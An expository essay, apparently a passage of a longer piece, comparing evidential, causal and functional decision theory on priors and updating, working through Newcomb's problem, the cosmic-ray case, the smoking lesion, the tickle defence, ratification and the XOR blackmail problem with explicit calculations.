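# Priors and updating in functional and evidential decision theory

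## Priors, updating and the two theories

Evidential decision theory (EDT) and functional decision theory (FDT) are rival accounts of how an agent should choose, given her beliefs and desires. Under EDT, the right act is the one she would most like to learn she had done. Under FDT, it is the best output for her decision procedure, taking into account every place the procedure runs and every person who predicts it. Both theories use probabilities, so her choice can depend on her initial beliefs and on how she responds to later evidence. Philosophers have devised cases in which EDT seems to go wrong on these points, and proponents of FDT hold that their theory gets the same cases right.

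### Beliefs, evidence and plans

A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. An agent's prior is the set of credences she has before she receives some piece of evidence. A prior is relative to that evidence, so her credences tonight are her prior for tomorrow's news, even though they already reflect today's. Her utilities are numbers that represent how good she considers each outcome, and the expected utility of an option is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

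Suppose a traveller can drive over a bridge or take a ferry. Driving is worth 100 to her if the bridge is open and 0 if it is shut. The ferry is worth 60 either way. Her prior credence that the bridge is shut is 0.25, so driving has an expected utility of 0.75 × 100 = 75, which is more than the ferry's 60.

Before leaving she turns on the radio. The local station broadcasts a warning on 90% of the days when the bridge is shut and, by mistake, on 10% of the days when it is open. She hears a warning. The standard rule for what to believe next is conditionalisation, or updating: on learning E, replace the prior P(H) by

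P(H given E) = P(H and E) / P(E),

which has a value only if P(E) is above zero. The prior probability of a shut bridge with a warning is 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225, and that of an open bridge with a warning is 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.075, so a warning had a probability of 0.30. Her new credence that the bridge is shut is 0.225 / 0.30 = 0.75. Driving is now worth only 25, and she takes the ferry.

The traveller could have settled this before switching on the radio. A policy is a rule that assigns an act to every possible observation, and she can compare policies using only her prior. Taking the ferry after a warning and the bridge after silence has an expected value of 0.30 × 60 + 0.675 × 100 = 85.5, where 0.675 is the prior probability that the bridge is open and the radio silent. Always driving is worth 75, always taking the ferry 60, and the reverse policy (bridge after a warning, ferry after silence)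 49.5. The policy that is best ex ante (before the evidence arrives) prescribes the same act she chose after updating.

The best policy agrees with the acts she would choose after updating because the policy's value here is a sum with one term for each observation, and she can pick the best act for each term separately. Dividing a term by the probability of its observation gives the expected utility she would compute after updating, without changing the ranking of the acts. This reasoning assumes that what she would do after a warning has no bearing on how often warnings come, or on what happens to her on days without one. The assumption fails if a station manager can predict her reaction and decides on that basis whether to broadcast a warning. The best policy may then include an act that looks wrong once she has updated, in which case she has to choose between following the policy and acting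 on her updated beliefs.

A decision theory is updateful if it has an agent evaluate her options with probabilities conditioned on everything she has observed. It is updateless if it has her evaluate them with her prior, even after she has made observations. An agent who follows an updateless theory can still update her beliefs, because adopting a policy settles only what she will do. For example, a traveller who hears a warning that a bridge is shut may believe that it probably is, and still evaluate her options with her prior.

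### Three ways to weigh an option

EDT, FDT and their main competitor, causal decision theory (CDT), all have the agent maximise expected utility, but they differ in which probabilities they use to calculate it.

An agent who follows EDT treats her own act as evidence. She evaluates an act by conditionalising on performing it and working out how good she then expects the world to be. According to Arbital's online reference article *Evidential decision theories*, the formula for expected utility first appeared in this form, and was called "evidential" only once there were causal theories to contrast it with. The first attraction of EDT listed in the textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* is that conditional probability is much better understood than causation.

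Causal decision theorists reply that an act can be evidence of a good outcome without contributing to it. Conditioning on a low barometer needle raises one's credence in a storm, but intervening to push the needle down does not, because the push has no effect on the weather. An agent who follows CDT evaluates her acts as interventions. She supposes that she performs the act, works out what it would cause, and leaves the probability of everything else unchanged.

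FDT also works by intervention, but it intervenes on the output of the agent's decision function, the rule that takes in the agent's beliefs and goals and returns an act. The agent supposes that this function has a given output and works out what would follow, wherever that output makes a difference. Yudkowsky and Soares set the theory out at length in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), and Levinstein and Soares brought it into the *Journal of Philosophy* with *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2020). Its closest forerunners are the updateless decision theory of Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) and Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory (2010). Gauthier, Drescher and Spohn had also proposed related ideas, as had Meacham in *Binding and Its Consequences* (2009).

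Suppose two calculators on opposite sides of the globe are both working out 6288 + 1048. You can infer one's answer from the other's, although neither affects the other, because both answers depend on the same mathematical function. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation subjunctive dependence, and FDT relies on it. Now suppose both calculators also happen to be pink. If the owner of one had bought a green model instead, the other would still be pink. The colours don't depend on anything in common, so an FDT agent ignores this kind of match when she weighs her options.

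### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb invented the case that divides these theories in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed it in print in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone or take both. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already filled the boxes. He put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if he predicted that she would take only that box, and left it empty if he predicted that she would take both.

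An EDT agent conditions on each act in turn. Given that she takes one box, the million is there with probability 0.99; given that she takes both, with probability 0.01. Counting a dollar as one unit of utility:

- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

So she takes one box. (Yudkowsky and Soares mistakenly print $999,000 for the upper sum.) The predictor could be much less accurate. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) derives the general condition for one-boxing: a prediction of two-boxing must be more probable given two-boxing than given one-boxing, by a margin greater than the small prize divided by the large one. Here the margin is 0.98 and the ratio of the prizes is 0.001. A predictor who was right 50.1% of the time, whichever way people chose, would be enough.

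A CDT agent notes that nothing she does now can alter what is in the opaque box. Let p be her credence that it is full. That number goes into both sums unchanged:

- One box: p × $1,000,000
- Both boxes: p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Taking both boxes has an expected value $1,000 higher than taking one, for every value of p. If she thinks the box is equally likely to be full or empty, for example, she compares $500,000 for taking one box with $501,000 for taking both. She therefore takes both, but the predictor has almost certainly foreseen this and left the box empty, so she usually gets $1,000.

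The FDT agent supposes that her decision function returns "one box", and then that it returns "both". The predictor made his forecast by modelling that function, so in her supposition the forecast changes along with her act. Kocurek's *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* describes the function's output as in effect a common cause of the decision and the prediction. Her expected payoffs are therefore $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for both, the same as under EDT, and she takes one box.

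After more than fifty years, philosophers still do not agree on which of these agents has chosen well. Defenders of one-boxing point out that those who take one box almost always leave with a million. Defenders of two-boxing imagine a well-wisher who looks inside the opaque box and signals the better option. She will signal "take both" whether the box is full or empty, so the agent can follow her advice without waiting for it. On this view, one-boxers' wealth does not show that they chose well. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* compares them with business-class passengers, who are richer than economy passengers but did not get rich by flying business class. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the predictor rewards a predicted act, not a way of thinking, and that anyone can earn the reward by predictably taking one box. They also deny that the well-wisher's reasoning is neutral, because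 it holds the prediction fixed while the act varies, and the two sides disagree about whether an agent should do that.

EDT and FDT differ even though their sums are equal. Suppose the predictor had relied on a birthmark that the agent cannot see and that merely happens to be common among one-boxers. The statistics might be just as good, and on those statistics the EDT agent would still take one box. The FDT agent would take both, because the contents of the box would no longer depend on what her decision function returns. Her choice therefore requires a judgement about how the predictor works, and that judgement is open to challenge. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026), a defence of CDT, arranges four problems in a series: a lesion that causes both cancer and a desire to smoke, a lesion that affects the smoker's decision rule, a prediction that is the same for every participant,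 and the standard Newcomb problem. Opponents of CDT have to say at which step they begin to disagree with it. The paper also contends that, in its own concrete version of Newcomb's problem, the argument from riches would count against FDT as much as against CDT, if it counts at all.

### Consequences and updating

In Newcomb's problem the agent sees nothing informative before she chooses, so it makes no difference whether she updates. When she does see something informative, it becomes important to separate two questions that a decision theory has to answer. The first is whether she computes the consequences of an option by conditioning on it, by intervening on it causally, or by intervening on her decision function. The second is whether she updates on what she has observed before computing them. Discussions of FDT often conflate these questions because FDT differs from EDT on both.

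*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) separates how a theory computes consequences from how it treats observations. Its diagrams have one node for each event and another for the mechanism behind it. For a decision, that mechanism is the agent's decision rule, which is the same as her policy in problems with a single decision. Combining three ways of computing consequences with two ways of treating observations gives six theories.

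| | Conditioning | Causal intervention | Intervention that follows logical dependence too |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Updateful**: evaluate an act, given the observation | EDT | CDT | Updateful FDT |
| **Updateless**: evaluate a decision rule, with the prior | Updateless EDT | Updateless CDT | FDT |

"EDT" and "CDT" usually refer to updateful theories and "FDT" to an updateless one, so FDT and EDT differ both in whether the agent updates on its observations and in how it evaluates its options.

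MacDermott and colleagues run all six on Newcomb's problem and two others. The first is a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, where the predictor supplies the million if he predicts that the agent will take only one box after seeing the money. The second is a prisoner's dilemma between two agents with identical source code. Each agent does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

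| Theory | Newcomb | Transparent boxes, million visible | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | one box | both boxes | cooperate |
| CDT | both boxes | both boxes | defect |
| Updateful FDT | one box | both boxes | cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | one box | one box | cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | one box | one box | defect |
| FDT | one box | one box | cooperate |

When the boxes in Newcomb's problem are transparent, an agent's choice depends on whether she updates on what she sees, not on how she computes consequences. If she updates on seeing the million, she is choosing between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000, so she takes both boxes. If she instead evaluates decision rules from her prior, the rule "take one box on seeing the million" makes it very likely that the million will be there, so she takes one box.

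Even the updateless CDT agent takes one box. Her decision rule was in place before the prediction, and the predictor based his forecast on it, so a different rule would have physically caused a different forecast. She defects against her twin because, although both agents' rules come from the same source code, physically changing one agent's rule would not change the other's. The FDT agent instead supposes that the code yields a different rule wherever it runs, which changes her twin's act along with her own.

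To be updateless, as the same authors point out, an agent has to evaluate decision rules instead of acts and also stop conditioning on what she sees. If she evaluates rules but still conditions, she will nearly always make the same choice as the updateful agent. Updatelessness also makes no difference in a game where each player makes a single choice without observing anything first, which is why the twin problem has the same result in both rows of each column.

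An agent who never updates can still learn from experience, in the sense that her acts come to fit the evidence. In an example from Dai's paper, an urn holds five red and five white balls. After each draw, an algorithm must state the probability that the next ball is red, and it earns a score for accuracy. The algorithm has no updating step. For each history of draws it might face, it chooses the output that scores best over all the possible orders of drawing. That output is the share of red balls among those remaining, which is what conditionalisation would give.

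MacDermott and colleagues' grid also simplifies FDT by treating the agent as choosing her whole decision rule, or policy. In the formula that Yudkowsky and Soares published, she instead chooses an act for the observation she has actually made. She does not conditionalise on the observation; it only determines which output of her decision function she is choosing. Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote that they too prefer the policy version, and that the difference matters in certain problems with several agents but in none of the cases in their paper.

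For example, two copies of one agent wake in separate rooms, one red and one blue, and win a prize only if they press different buttons. A copy who considers only what to press in a red room has no reason to prefer left or right unless she already has a view about what the same procedure returns in a blue room. If she instead chooses a complete policy, she can settle on "left in red, right in blue", and the other copy will settle on it too because she does the same calculation and breaks ties in the same way.

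On all three problems in the table, EDT gives the same answers as updateful FDT, and updateless EDT gives the same answers as FDT. FDT therefore differs from EDT there only because it does not update, not because it intervenes on the decision function. Newcomb's problem cannot show that FDT repairs a flaw in EDT, because the two theories agree on it. Isaacs and Levinstein (2023), who think EDT is flawed, note this agreement in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*. Testing whether FDT improves on EDT requires cases where EDT gives an answer that its critics reject and FDT gives a different one. Does FDT avoid EDT's difficulties in those cases, and if so, is it because the FDT agent counts only what depends on her decision function, or because she does not update?

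## How evidential decision theory depends on beliefs about one's own choice

Yudkowsky and Soares write EDT's rule for choosing as a formula. Let x stand for everything the agent has observed and V for the utility of the outcome. She performs whichever act a maximises

E(V given Obs = x and Act = a),

where E stands for the expected value. To calculate it she uses conditional probabilities, and the denominator of each is the probability of the condition. Here the condition includes the agent's own act, so she needs a credence about what she will do before she can work out what to do.

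The framework that most economists use, which goes back to Leonard Savage, does not require an agent to have beliefs about her own choice, because it assigns probabilities to states of the world but not to acts. Richard Jeffrey, who gave EDT its standard form, treated states, acts and outcomes as propositions, so an agent can have a credence in any of them. Philosophers still dispute whether she can have a credence about an act while deliberating about it. If she cannot, she has no way to compare her options using Jeffrey's version of EDT. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, sets the dispute aside and assumes that she can have such credences.

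### Acts with probability zero

If the agent is certain that she will not perform an act, the denominator is zero and the fraction is undefined. Yudkowsky and Soares adopt the convention that she then ignores the act, which can lead to absurd choices. Suppose she can take either $1 or $100 and is certain that she will take $1. Taking $100 has probability zero, so taking $1 is the only act she can evaluate, and she takes it. Wolfgang Spohn observed in 1977 that an EDT agent with suitably extreme credences might do anything, whatever else she knows about the world.

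This is why Yudkowsky and Soares say that an EDT agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem unless she is already certain that she will take both. If her credence that she will take one box is strictly between 0 and 1, she compares an expected $990,000 for taking one box with $11,000 for taking both. These sums depend on how accurate the predictor is given each choice, not on how probable the choice is, so they are the same whether her credence is 0.999 or 0.001. If her credence is exactly 0, she cannot compute the value of taking one box, so she takes both, as she was certain she would.

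Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, point out that certainty of this kind arises naturally in a deterministic world. An agent with a sufficiently accurate description of herself and her surroundings would assign probability zero to every act except the one she will perform, so she would have only one act to evaluate. Defenders of EDT usually answer that no agent should be so certain about herself, because there is always some small chance that a cosmic ray will strike her brain and make her do something she had not decided to do. Every act then has a probability above zero, and she can evaluate them all.

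### The cosmic-ray case

Yudkowsky and Soares turn this defence into a counterexample. An agent again chooses between $1 and $100, but there is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will reverse her choice, in which case she will have to pay $1,000 for a hospital check-up. An agent who almost always takes $1 will regard taking $100 as a sign that a ray has hit her, so she will take $1 to avoid the bad news.

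They put no number on the risk and do not work out where her choice changes, but the arithmetic is short. Let e be the chance of a hit, and let q be her prior credence that she will settle on $100. She could end up with $100 either because she settled on it and no ray hit her, which has probability q(1 − e), or because she settled on $1 and a ray switched her choice, which has probability (1 − q)e. Therefore

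P(hit given that she takes $100) = (1 − q)e / [q(1 − e) + (1 − q)e].

If e is one in a million, her calculations come out as follows.

| Prior credence that she will settle on $100 | Probability of a hit, given that she takes $100 | Expected value of taking $100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −$900 |
| 1 in a million | 0.50 | −$400 |
| 9 in a million | 0.10 | $0 |
| 10 in a million | 0.09 | $9 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.001 | $99 |

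For credences this low, taking $1 has an expected value of almost exactly $1. The two acts are equally good when the probability of a hit, given that she takes $100, is 0.099, which happens when q is about 9.1 in a million. She takes $1 if q is lower than that and $100 if it is higher.

Suppose her prior is 5 in a million. She calculates that taking $100 would cost her about $67 on average, so she takes $1, as she had expected to. She will never learn otherwise from experience, because on the rare occasions when she does take $100, a ray has hit her and she loses $900. An agent who starts at 20 in a million values the same act at about $52 and takes $100. When she notices that she chooses this way, her credence that she will do so rises, which gives her even more reason to continue. Both agents' beliefs fit their behaviour, but the first agent gives up $99 almost every time.

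The FDT agent supposes that her decision function returns "$100", and then that it returns "$1". A ray is equally likely to hit her in either case. Her expected payoffs are about $99.999 and $0.999, so she takes $100. She doesn't use her credence about which output the function will return in either calculation. A CDT agent also takes $100, because her act has no effect on cosmic rays. The agents observe nothing before choosing, so FDT's advantage over EDT in this case must come from how an FDT agent works out the consequences of her options, rather than from declining to update.

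A defender of EDT could reply that the case misdescribes the options, because the agent controls what she settles on, not what a ray makes her do afterwards. If she conditions on settling on $100, the chance of a hit is still one in a million, and she gets the same sums as the FDT agent for every prior above zero. Yudkowsky and Soares mention such a theory in a footnote, an evidential version of FDT in which the agent conditions on the output of her decision function. They do not adopt it because nobody has yet defined probabilities conditional on a false mathematical statement, such as the statement that a function returns something it does not return. The cosmic-ray case is therefore an objection to EDT as the formula states it, with physical acts as the options, but a much weaker objection to a version in which the agent conditions on her decisions. Even in that version, she cannot evaluate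 a decision that she is certain not to make.

Soares and Fallenstein, who used an earlier version of the case, attribute the problem to the correlations, not to acts having zero probability. When an agent conditions on an act, she also accepts the most likely explanation for her performing it. Making every act slightly uncertain ensures that the conditional probabilities are defined, but it does not remove those explanations.

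### The smoking lesion

The best-known objection to EDT is the smoking lesion problem, which the philosopher Brian Skyrms devised in 1980. In an imaginary world, smoking does not cause lung cancer, but a lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, people with the lesion get a fatal cancer 99% of the time, and people without it 1% of the time. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent, and not dying of cancer is worth $1,000,000. She cannot tell whether she has the lesion.

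Let s be the probability that she has the lesion if she smokes, and r the probability that she has it if she refrains. An EDT agent compares:

- Smoke: $1,000 + $1,000,000 × (0.99 − 0.98s)
- Refrain: $1,000,000 × (0.99 − 0.98r)

She refrains if $980,000 × (s − r) is more than $1,000, that is, if s exceeds r by more than 1/980, or about 0.1 percentage points. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, everyone who smokes has the lesion and nobody else does, so smoking is worth $11,000 and refraining $990,000, exactly as in Newcomb's problem. Much weaker correlations would also lead her to refrain. If 30% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers had the lesion, for example, she would value smoking at $697,000 and refraining at $892,000.

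Almost everyone who has written about the case thinks she should smoke. She either has the lesion or does not, and refraining will not change that. If she refrains, she gives up $1,000 only to avoid evidence that she has the lesion.

The FDT agent smokes. Yudkowsky and Soares model the lesion as determining which of two sets of preferences a person has. Those with the lesion value smoking at $1,000, those without it slightly dislike smoking, and nobody can tell by introspection which preferences are hers. Each set of preferences has its own decision function. Suppose the lesion has a prior probability of 0.2, and that people who dislike smoking refrain. The agent with the lesion supposes that her function returns "smoke", and then that it returns "refrain":

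- Smoke: 0.2 × $11,000 + 0.8 × $990,000 = $794,200
- Refrain: 0.2 × $10,000 + 0.8 × $990,000 = $794,000

The probability of the lesion is 0.2 in both sums because she intervenes on a function's output, and the lesion does not depend on that output. The difference is only $200 because this function controls her action only if she has the lesion.

Yudkowsky and Soares nevertheless think the case is unfair to EDT and recommend that philosophers stop using it. The agent has to choose without knowing what she wants. Her credences are also hard to justify. If she lived among EDT agents, none of them would smoke, so smoking would not be correlated with the lesion. For her credences to be accurate, the people around her must choose by some other method, and she must not know that she is different from them. *Smoking Lesion Steelman* describes a variant meant to avoid an objection to the classic case.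 CDT solves this variant and EDT does not, even if the agent does not update.

### Noticing what one wants

Whether smoking is bad news depends on what the agent knows about how the lesion leads people to smoke. A causal diagram can show arrows from the lesion to smoking and to cancer, but *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* describes such a diagram as only an aid to intuition until it is specified further. *Evidential Decision Theory via Partial Markov Categories* (2023) formally models the case in which a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke. The argument for refraining also requires the assumption, usually left implicit, that people with this desire are more likely to smoke.

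Ellery Eells based a defence of EDT on this link in the early 1980s. Philosophers call it the tickle defence, after an example in which the agent in Newcomb's problem feels a tickle in her little finger if, and only if, the opaque box contains the million. Once she has noticed whether the tickle is there, it screens off her choice from the money, meaning that her choice gives her no further evidence about what the box contains. Eells argued that a rational agent's knowledge of her own beliefs and desires always screens off her choice in the same way. Later writers called this knowledge a metatickle.

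Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, sets out the argument in steps. Let T be a full description of the agent's beliefs and desires. Eells assumes that a common cause, such as the lesion, can influence a rational person's act only by influencing T. Given T, then, she is as likely to smoke with the lesion as without it:

P(smoke given T and lesion) = P(smoke given T and no lesion).

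Independence is symmetric, so, given T, she is as likely to have the lesion if she smokes as if she refrains. Cancer depends on the lesion and not on smoking, so the probability of cancer given T is also the same whether or not she smokes. If she knows T, smoking gives her no further evidence that she will get cancer, and it gains her $1,000.

The agent updates on her motives before she evaluates her acts. Suppose that 20% of people have the lesion, and that 90% of those with it and 10% of those without it feel a craving. Whether or not they have the lesion, 80% of people with the craving smoke, as do 5% of people without it. If the agent ignores her craving, she puts the probability of the lesion at 0.59 if she smokes and 0.07 if she doesn't, so she refrains. If she notices the craving, her credence in the lesion rises from 0.20 to 0.69. It stays at 0.69 whether or not she smokes, so she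 may as well smoke.

The screening off has to be almost perfect because a million dollars is at stake against a thousand. Even a slight influence of the lesion that bypasses the agent's known motives brings the problem back. If 81% of people with both the craving and the lesion smoke, while the figure for people with the craving alone stays at 80%, the probability of the lesion is about 1.4 percentage points higher if she smokes than if she refrains. That is well above the threshold of 0.1 points, so she values refraining at about $12,400 more than smoking.

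David Lewis accepted that a fully rational agent who knows her own mind will never face a Newcomb problem, but he objected to the tickle defence because he thought a decision theory should also advise people who are only partly rational. Something other than such a person's beliefs and desires may influence her choice, or she may not know how strong her desires are until she acts. Eells's partial answer was that an agent could reasonably believe that her training and general make-up determine how she reasons, and that any influence of the lesion on her reasoning is negligible. This is plausible if the lesion produces a craving, but it does not help if the case stipulates that the lesion acts on the decision rule itself. Huttegger replies to Lewis that any decision theory is difficult for an imperfect agent to follow. For example, a CDT agent has to judge what causes what, and she may be unable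 to. Huttegger thinks that philosophers should compare the best version of each theory.

### What the defence costs in Newcomb's problem

If an agent's motives screen off the lesion, they may also screen off the predictor. Suppose that once she knows her beliefs and desires, her credence that the opaque box is full doesn't depend on which boxes she takes. Taking both is then worth $1,000 more, so the EDT agent takes both. Eells welcomed this result because he wanted EDT to agree with CDT, but it is a serious problem for anyone who thinks one-boxing is correct. An EDT agent takes one box and refrains from smoking without the defence, but takes both boxes and smokes with it. An FDT agent takes one box and smokes.

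Allan Gibbard and William Harper argued in 1978 that nobody can consistently take one box and also smoke, as the FDT agent does, because the two problems have the same structure. In each, something the agent can no longer affect determines whether she gets the million, and she then decides whether to accept a further thousand. Yudkowsky and Soares answer with a thought experiment from Yudkowsky's 2010 work, in which a CDT agent is offered two binding commitments. Before the predictor examines her, she can commit to taking one box. Before any cancer develops, she can commit to not smoking. She will accept the first because it makes the million much more likely, and decline the second because it does nothing for her health. So even by CDT's standards, the two problems differ in a way that affects some choices. But the thought experiment does not show that she should take one box after the predictor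 has left, which is the point in dispute.

An EDT agent may also be able to smoke and take one box. According to *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, Arif Ahmed, the best-known recent defender of EDT, accepts the tickle defence for the smoking lesion but supports one-boxing in Newcomb's problem. These positions are compatible if the lesion works through a desire the agent can notice, while the predictor has information about how she chooses that she cannot get by introspection. Some definitions of Newcomb's problem guarantee this. *When to take one box, when to take two* requires that nothing the agent knows while deliberating, including which way she is leaning, should change her estimate of the predictor's accuracy given her choice. On that definition, an agent whose tickle already settles what she should believe about the prediction is not facing Newcomb's problem. The tickle defence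 forces her to take both boxes only if she knows herself as well as the predictor knows her.

### Ratification

Jeffrey proposed a related repair that does not mention common causes. He held that an agent should judge the news value of her acts by the beliefs she will have once she has made up her mind, rather than those she has when she starts deliberating. To test an option, she supposes that she has decided on it, updates on that decision, and compares carrying it out with doing something else at the last moment. The option is ratifiable if carrying it out is still best.

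Refraining from smoking is not ratifiable. Suppose that someone who has decided to refrain has a 7% probability of having the lesion. If, once she has decided, her action gives her no further evidence about the lesion, the probability stays at 7% whether she refrains or smokes, and smoking is worth $1,000 more. Someone who has decided to smoke may have a 59% probability of having the lesion, but that probability also doesn't depend on whether she carries out her decision, so smoking is ratifiable.

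The same test rules out one-boxing if the predictor has forecast the agent's decision and ignores last-minute changes. If she has decided to take one box, she expects $990,000 from doing so and $991,000 from switching to both. If she has decided to take both, she expects $11,000 from doing so and $10,000 from switching to one, so only taking both boxes is ratifiable. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that the tickle defence and ratification can both be seen as reducing the agent's credence in one-boxing to zero, after which she takes both boxes because she can no longer evaluate the alternative.

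Ratification does not help in the cosmic-ray case. An agent who has decided to take $1 would take $100 only if a ray hit her, so she values carrying out her decision at $1 and departing from it at −$900. Taking $1 is therefore ratifiable, and by the same reasoning so is taking $100. Greater self-knowledge does not help either, because an agent who learns that she is inclined to take $1 becomes even more confident that taking $100 would mean a ray had hit her. To reach the right answer, she has to compare the two decisions, as the defender of EDT suggested earlier, instead of testing each one separately.

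### Whether deliberation gets that far

Eells and Jeffrey both rely on what the agent knows at the end of her deliberation, but neither fully explains how she reaches that point. Skyrms tried to model the process and found that she may never reach it. In his model of Newcomb's problem, the agent has a credence p that she will take both boxes. p rises when taking both boxes has the higher expected value under EDT and falls when taking one box does. She also learns about her own motives as she deliberates, so the difference between the probability of a full box given one choice and its probability given the other shrinks to zero as she becomes certain of either act.

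Taking one box is better as long as this gap is more than 0.001, the ratio of the prizes. Suppose the gap is 3.92p(1 − p), where p is her credence that she will take both boxes. If she starts completely undecided, at p = 0.5, the gap is 0.98 and one-boxing is far better, so she becomes more confident that she will take one box. This narrows the gap, which reaches 0.001 at about p = 0.00026. The two acts then have the same expected value, and she stops. If p fell any further, two-boxing would look better and she would move back, so she remains almost sure that she will take one box but cannot become certain of it. With these numbers, she becomes certain of taking both boxes only if her initial credence that she will do so is above about 0.9997. Her prior about her own choice thus determines where her deliberation ends, even when that prior is not 0 or 1.

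Huttegger argues that Skyrms has the agent stop deliberating too early. When two acts have the same expected value but the contents of the box still appear to depend on the choice, she may have more to learn about her own motives. In his model, the gap keeps shrinking for as long as she deliberates. It can close before she is certain of an act, and it then stays closed. She may lean towards one-boxing at first, but when the gap falls below 0.001 she starts to move towards two-boxing. From practically every starting point, she ends up certain that she will take both boxes.

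Huttegger's result that EDT and CDT agree depends on the assumption that deliberation closes the gap, and he does not claim that it always does. If the agent believes that the predictor knows more about how she chooses than she can discover, the gap may remain large, and she may take one box. He says that such an agent does not act with integrity, meaning that her choice is not based purely on her credences, her utilities and a decision rule she endorses. Believing this of herself may be uncomfortable, but he grants that it is not obviously irrational.

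Khan tests Huttegger's model on Death in Damascus. Death has predicted whether Tereza will stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and will be waiting wherever he expects her to be. Surviving adds 10 to her utility and fleeing subtracts 1. An ordinary EDT agent stays, because she will probably die in either city and staying avoids the loss from fleeing. A CDT agent cannot settle on a choice, because whichever city she expects to be in, she thinks Death is there and prefers the other. Under a more sophisticated form of CDT, she flees with a probability of 0.474. Khan finds that Huttegger's model does not reliably reproduce this answer, and that the result depends on exactly how the tickle works.

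Suppose deliberation has closed the gap, so that the probability d that Death is in Damascus no longer depends on what Tereza does. Staying is then worth 10(1 − d) and fleeing is worth 10d − 1. She should stay if d is below 0.55 and flee if it is above, so her choice depends on the value of d at which the gap closed. In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes is better by $1,000 whatever the probability at which the gap closes, so how it closes does not matter. Tereza's case also qualifies the charge that only EDT agents' choices depend on their beliefs about those choices, since the CDT agent's preference reverses whenever her prediction of herself does. The FDT agent stays because she expects Death to have predicted whatever her decision function returns.

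### Conditioning on causes

Vassend (2022) explains in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing* that both repairs are instances of a more general method: an EDT agent can imitate causal reasoning by holding the confounders fixed. A confounder is a variable that produces a correlation between an act and an outcome without the act influencing the outcome. In the smoking case, she could hold fixed the lesion, or the craving that lies between the lesion and the act. In ratification, she holds her own decision fixed.

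She can use this method even if she does not know whether she has the lesion. She calculates the value of smoking if she has it and if she does not, then averages the two using her prior of 0.20. She does the same for refraining. The original EDT calculation instead used weights of 0.59 for smoking and 0.07 for refraining, because it treated each act as evidence about the lesion. With the same weights for both acts, smoking is better by $1,000, which is also what a CDT agent would calculate.

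It is debatable whether an agent who does this is still following EDT. She has to know which variables to hold fixed, and the natural way to find out is to ask what causes what. A defender might say that EDT only specifies how an agent should use her conditional probabilities, not where she should get them. Vassend replies that if there are no limits on how she may justify them, the difference between EDT and CDT disappears. He also argues that EDT's imitation of CDT fails in some ordinary cases, without predictors or lesions, where the best act clearly will not influence the outcome the agent wants. He thinks EDT cannot represent the reasoning that makes such an act best, even when the agent conditions on confounders.

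This method and the tickle defence handle correlations that exist before the agent receives her evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares think EDT faces a harder problem when someone sends the agent a message whose arrival depends on how she will respond to it, because she may choose badly even if she knows her own motives perfectly.

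## Evidence that depends on the choice: the termite letter and the rigged light

A homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would do $1,000,000 worth of damage. She does not know whether the rumour is true. A predictor who is greedy but famously honest finds out, and also works out what she would do if he wrote to her asking for $1,000. He then sends her a letter if exactly one of these statements is true:

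- the house has no termites, and she will pay on receiving the letter;
- the house has termites, and she will not pay on receiving the letter.

The letter explains this rule, and she knows that he has kept to it. It arrives. Should she pay?

Yudkowsky and Soares call this the XOR blackmail problem. "XOR" is short for "exclusive or", which means one or the other but not both. They adapted the problem from Evidential Blackmail, which Soares and Fallenstein had published earlier. "Blackmail" is a loose name, because the predictor makes no threat and has no influence on the termites.

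### Four possible worlds

The house may or may not have termites, and the letter may or may not arrive, which makes four possible worlds. If the predictor never errs, the homeowner's policy for answering the letter rules out two of them.

| World | If her policy is to pay | If her policy is to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Termites, letter | ruled out | open: she loses $1,000,000 |
| Termites, no letter | open: she loses $1,000,000 | ruled out |
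| No termites, letter | open: she loses $1,000 | ruled out |
| No termites, no letter | ruled out | open: she loses nothing |

Termites are equally likely whether her policy is to pay or to refuse. Her policy only determines whether the letter comes when the house is sound, as it does if she would pay, or when the house has termites, as it does if she would refuse.

An EDT agent who has received the letter conditions on it, which leaves only the two worlds where it arrives, rather than comparing the two columns. Given that she pays, the probability of termites is 0 and she loses $1,000. Given that she refuses, the probability is 1 and she loses $1,000,000. She therefore pays whenever her prior for termites is strictly between 0 and 1.

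Before the letter came, whether she would pay was independent of whether she had termites. The two became correlated when she conditioned on the letter, because both had helped determine whether it would arrive. The same thing happens in a college that admits anyone who is good at either sport or exams. Among its students, being bad at sport is a sign of being good at exams, even if the two abilities are unrelated in the general population. The agent creates the correlation in the termite case by updating on a common effect, the letter, whereas the correlation in the smoking lesion problem comes from a common cause, the lesion.

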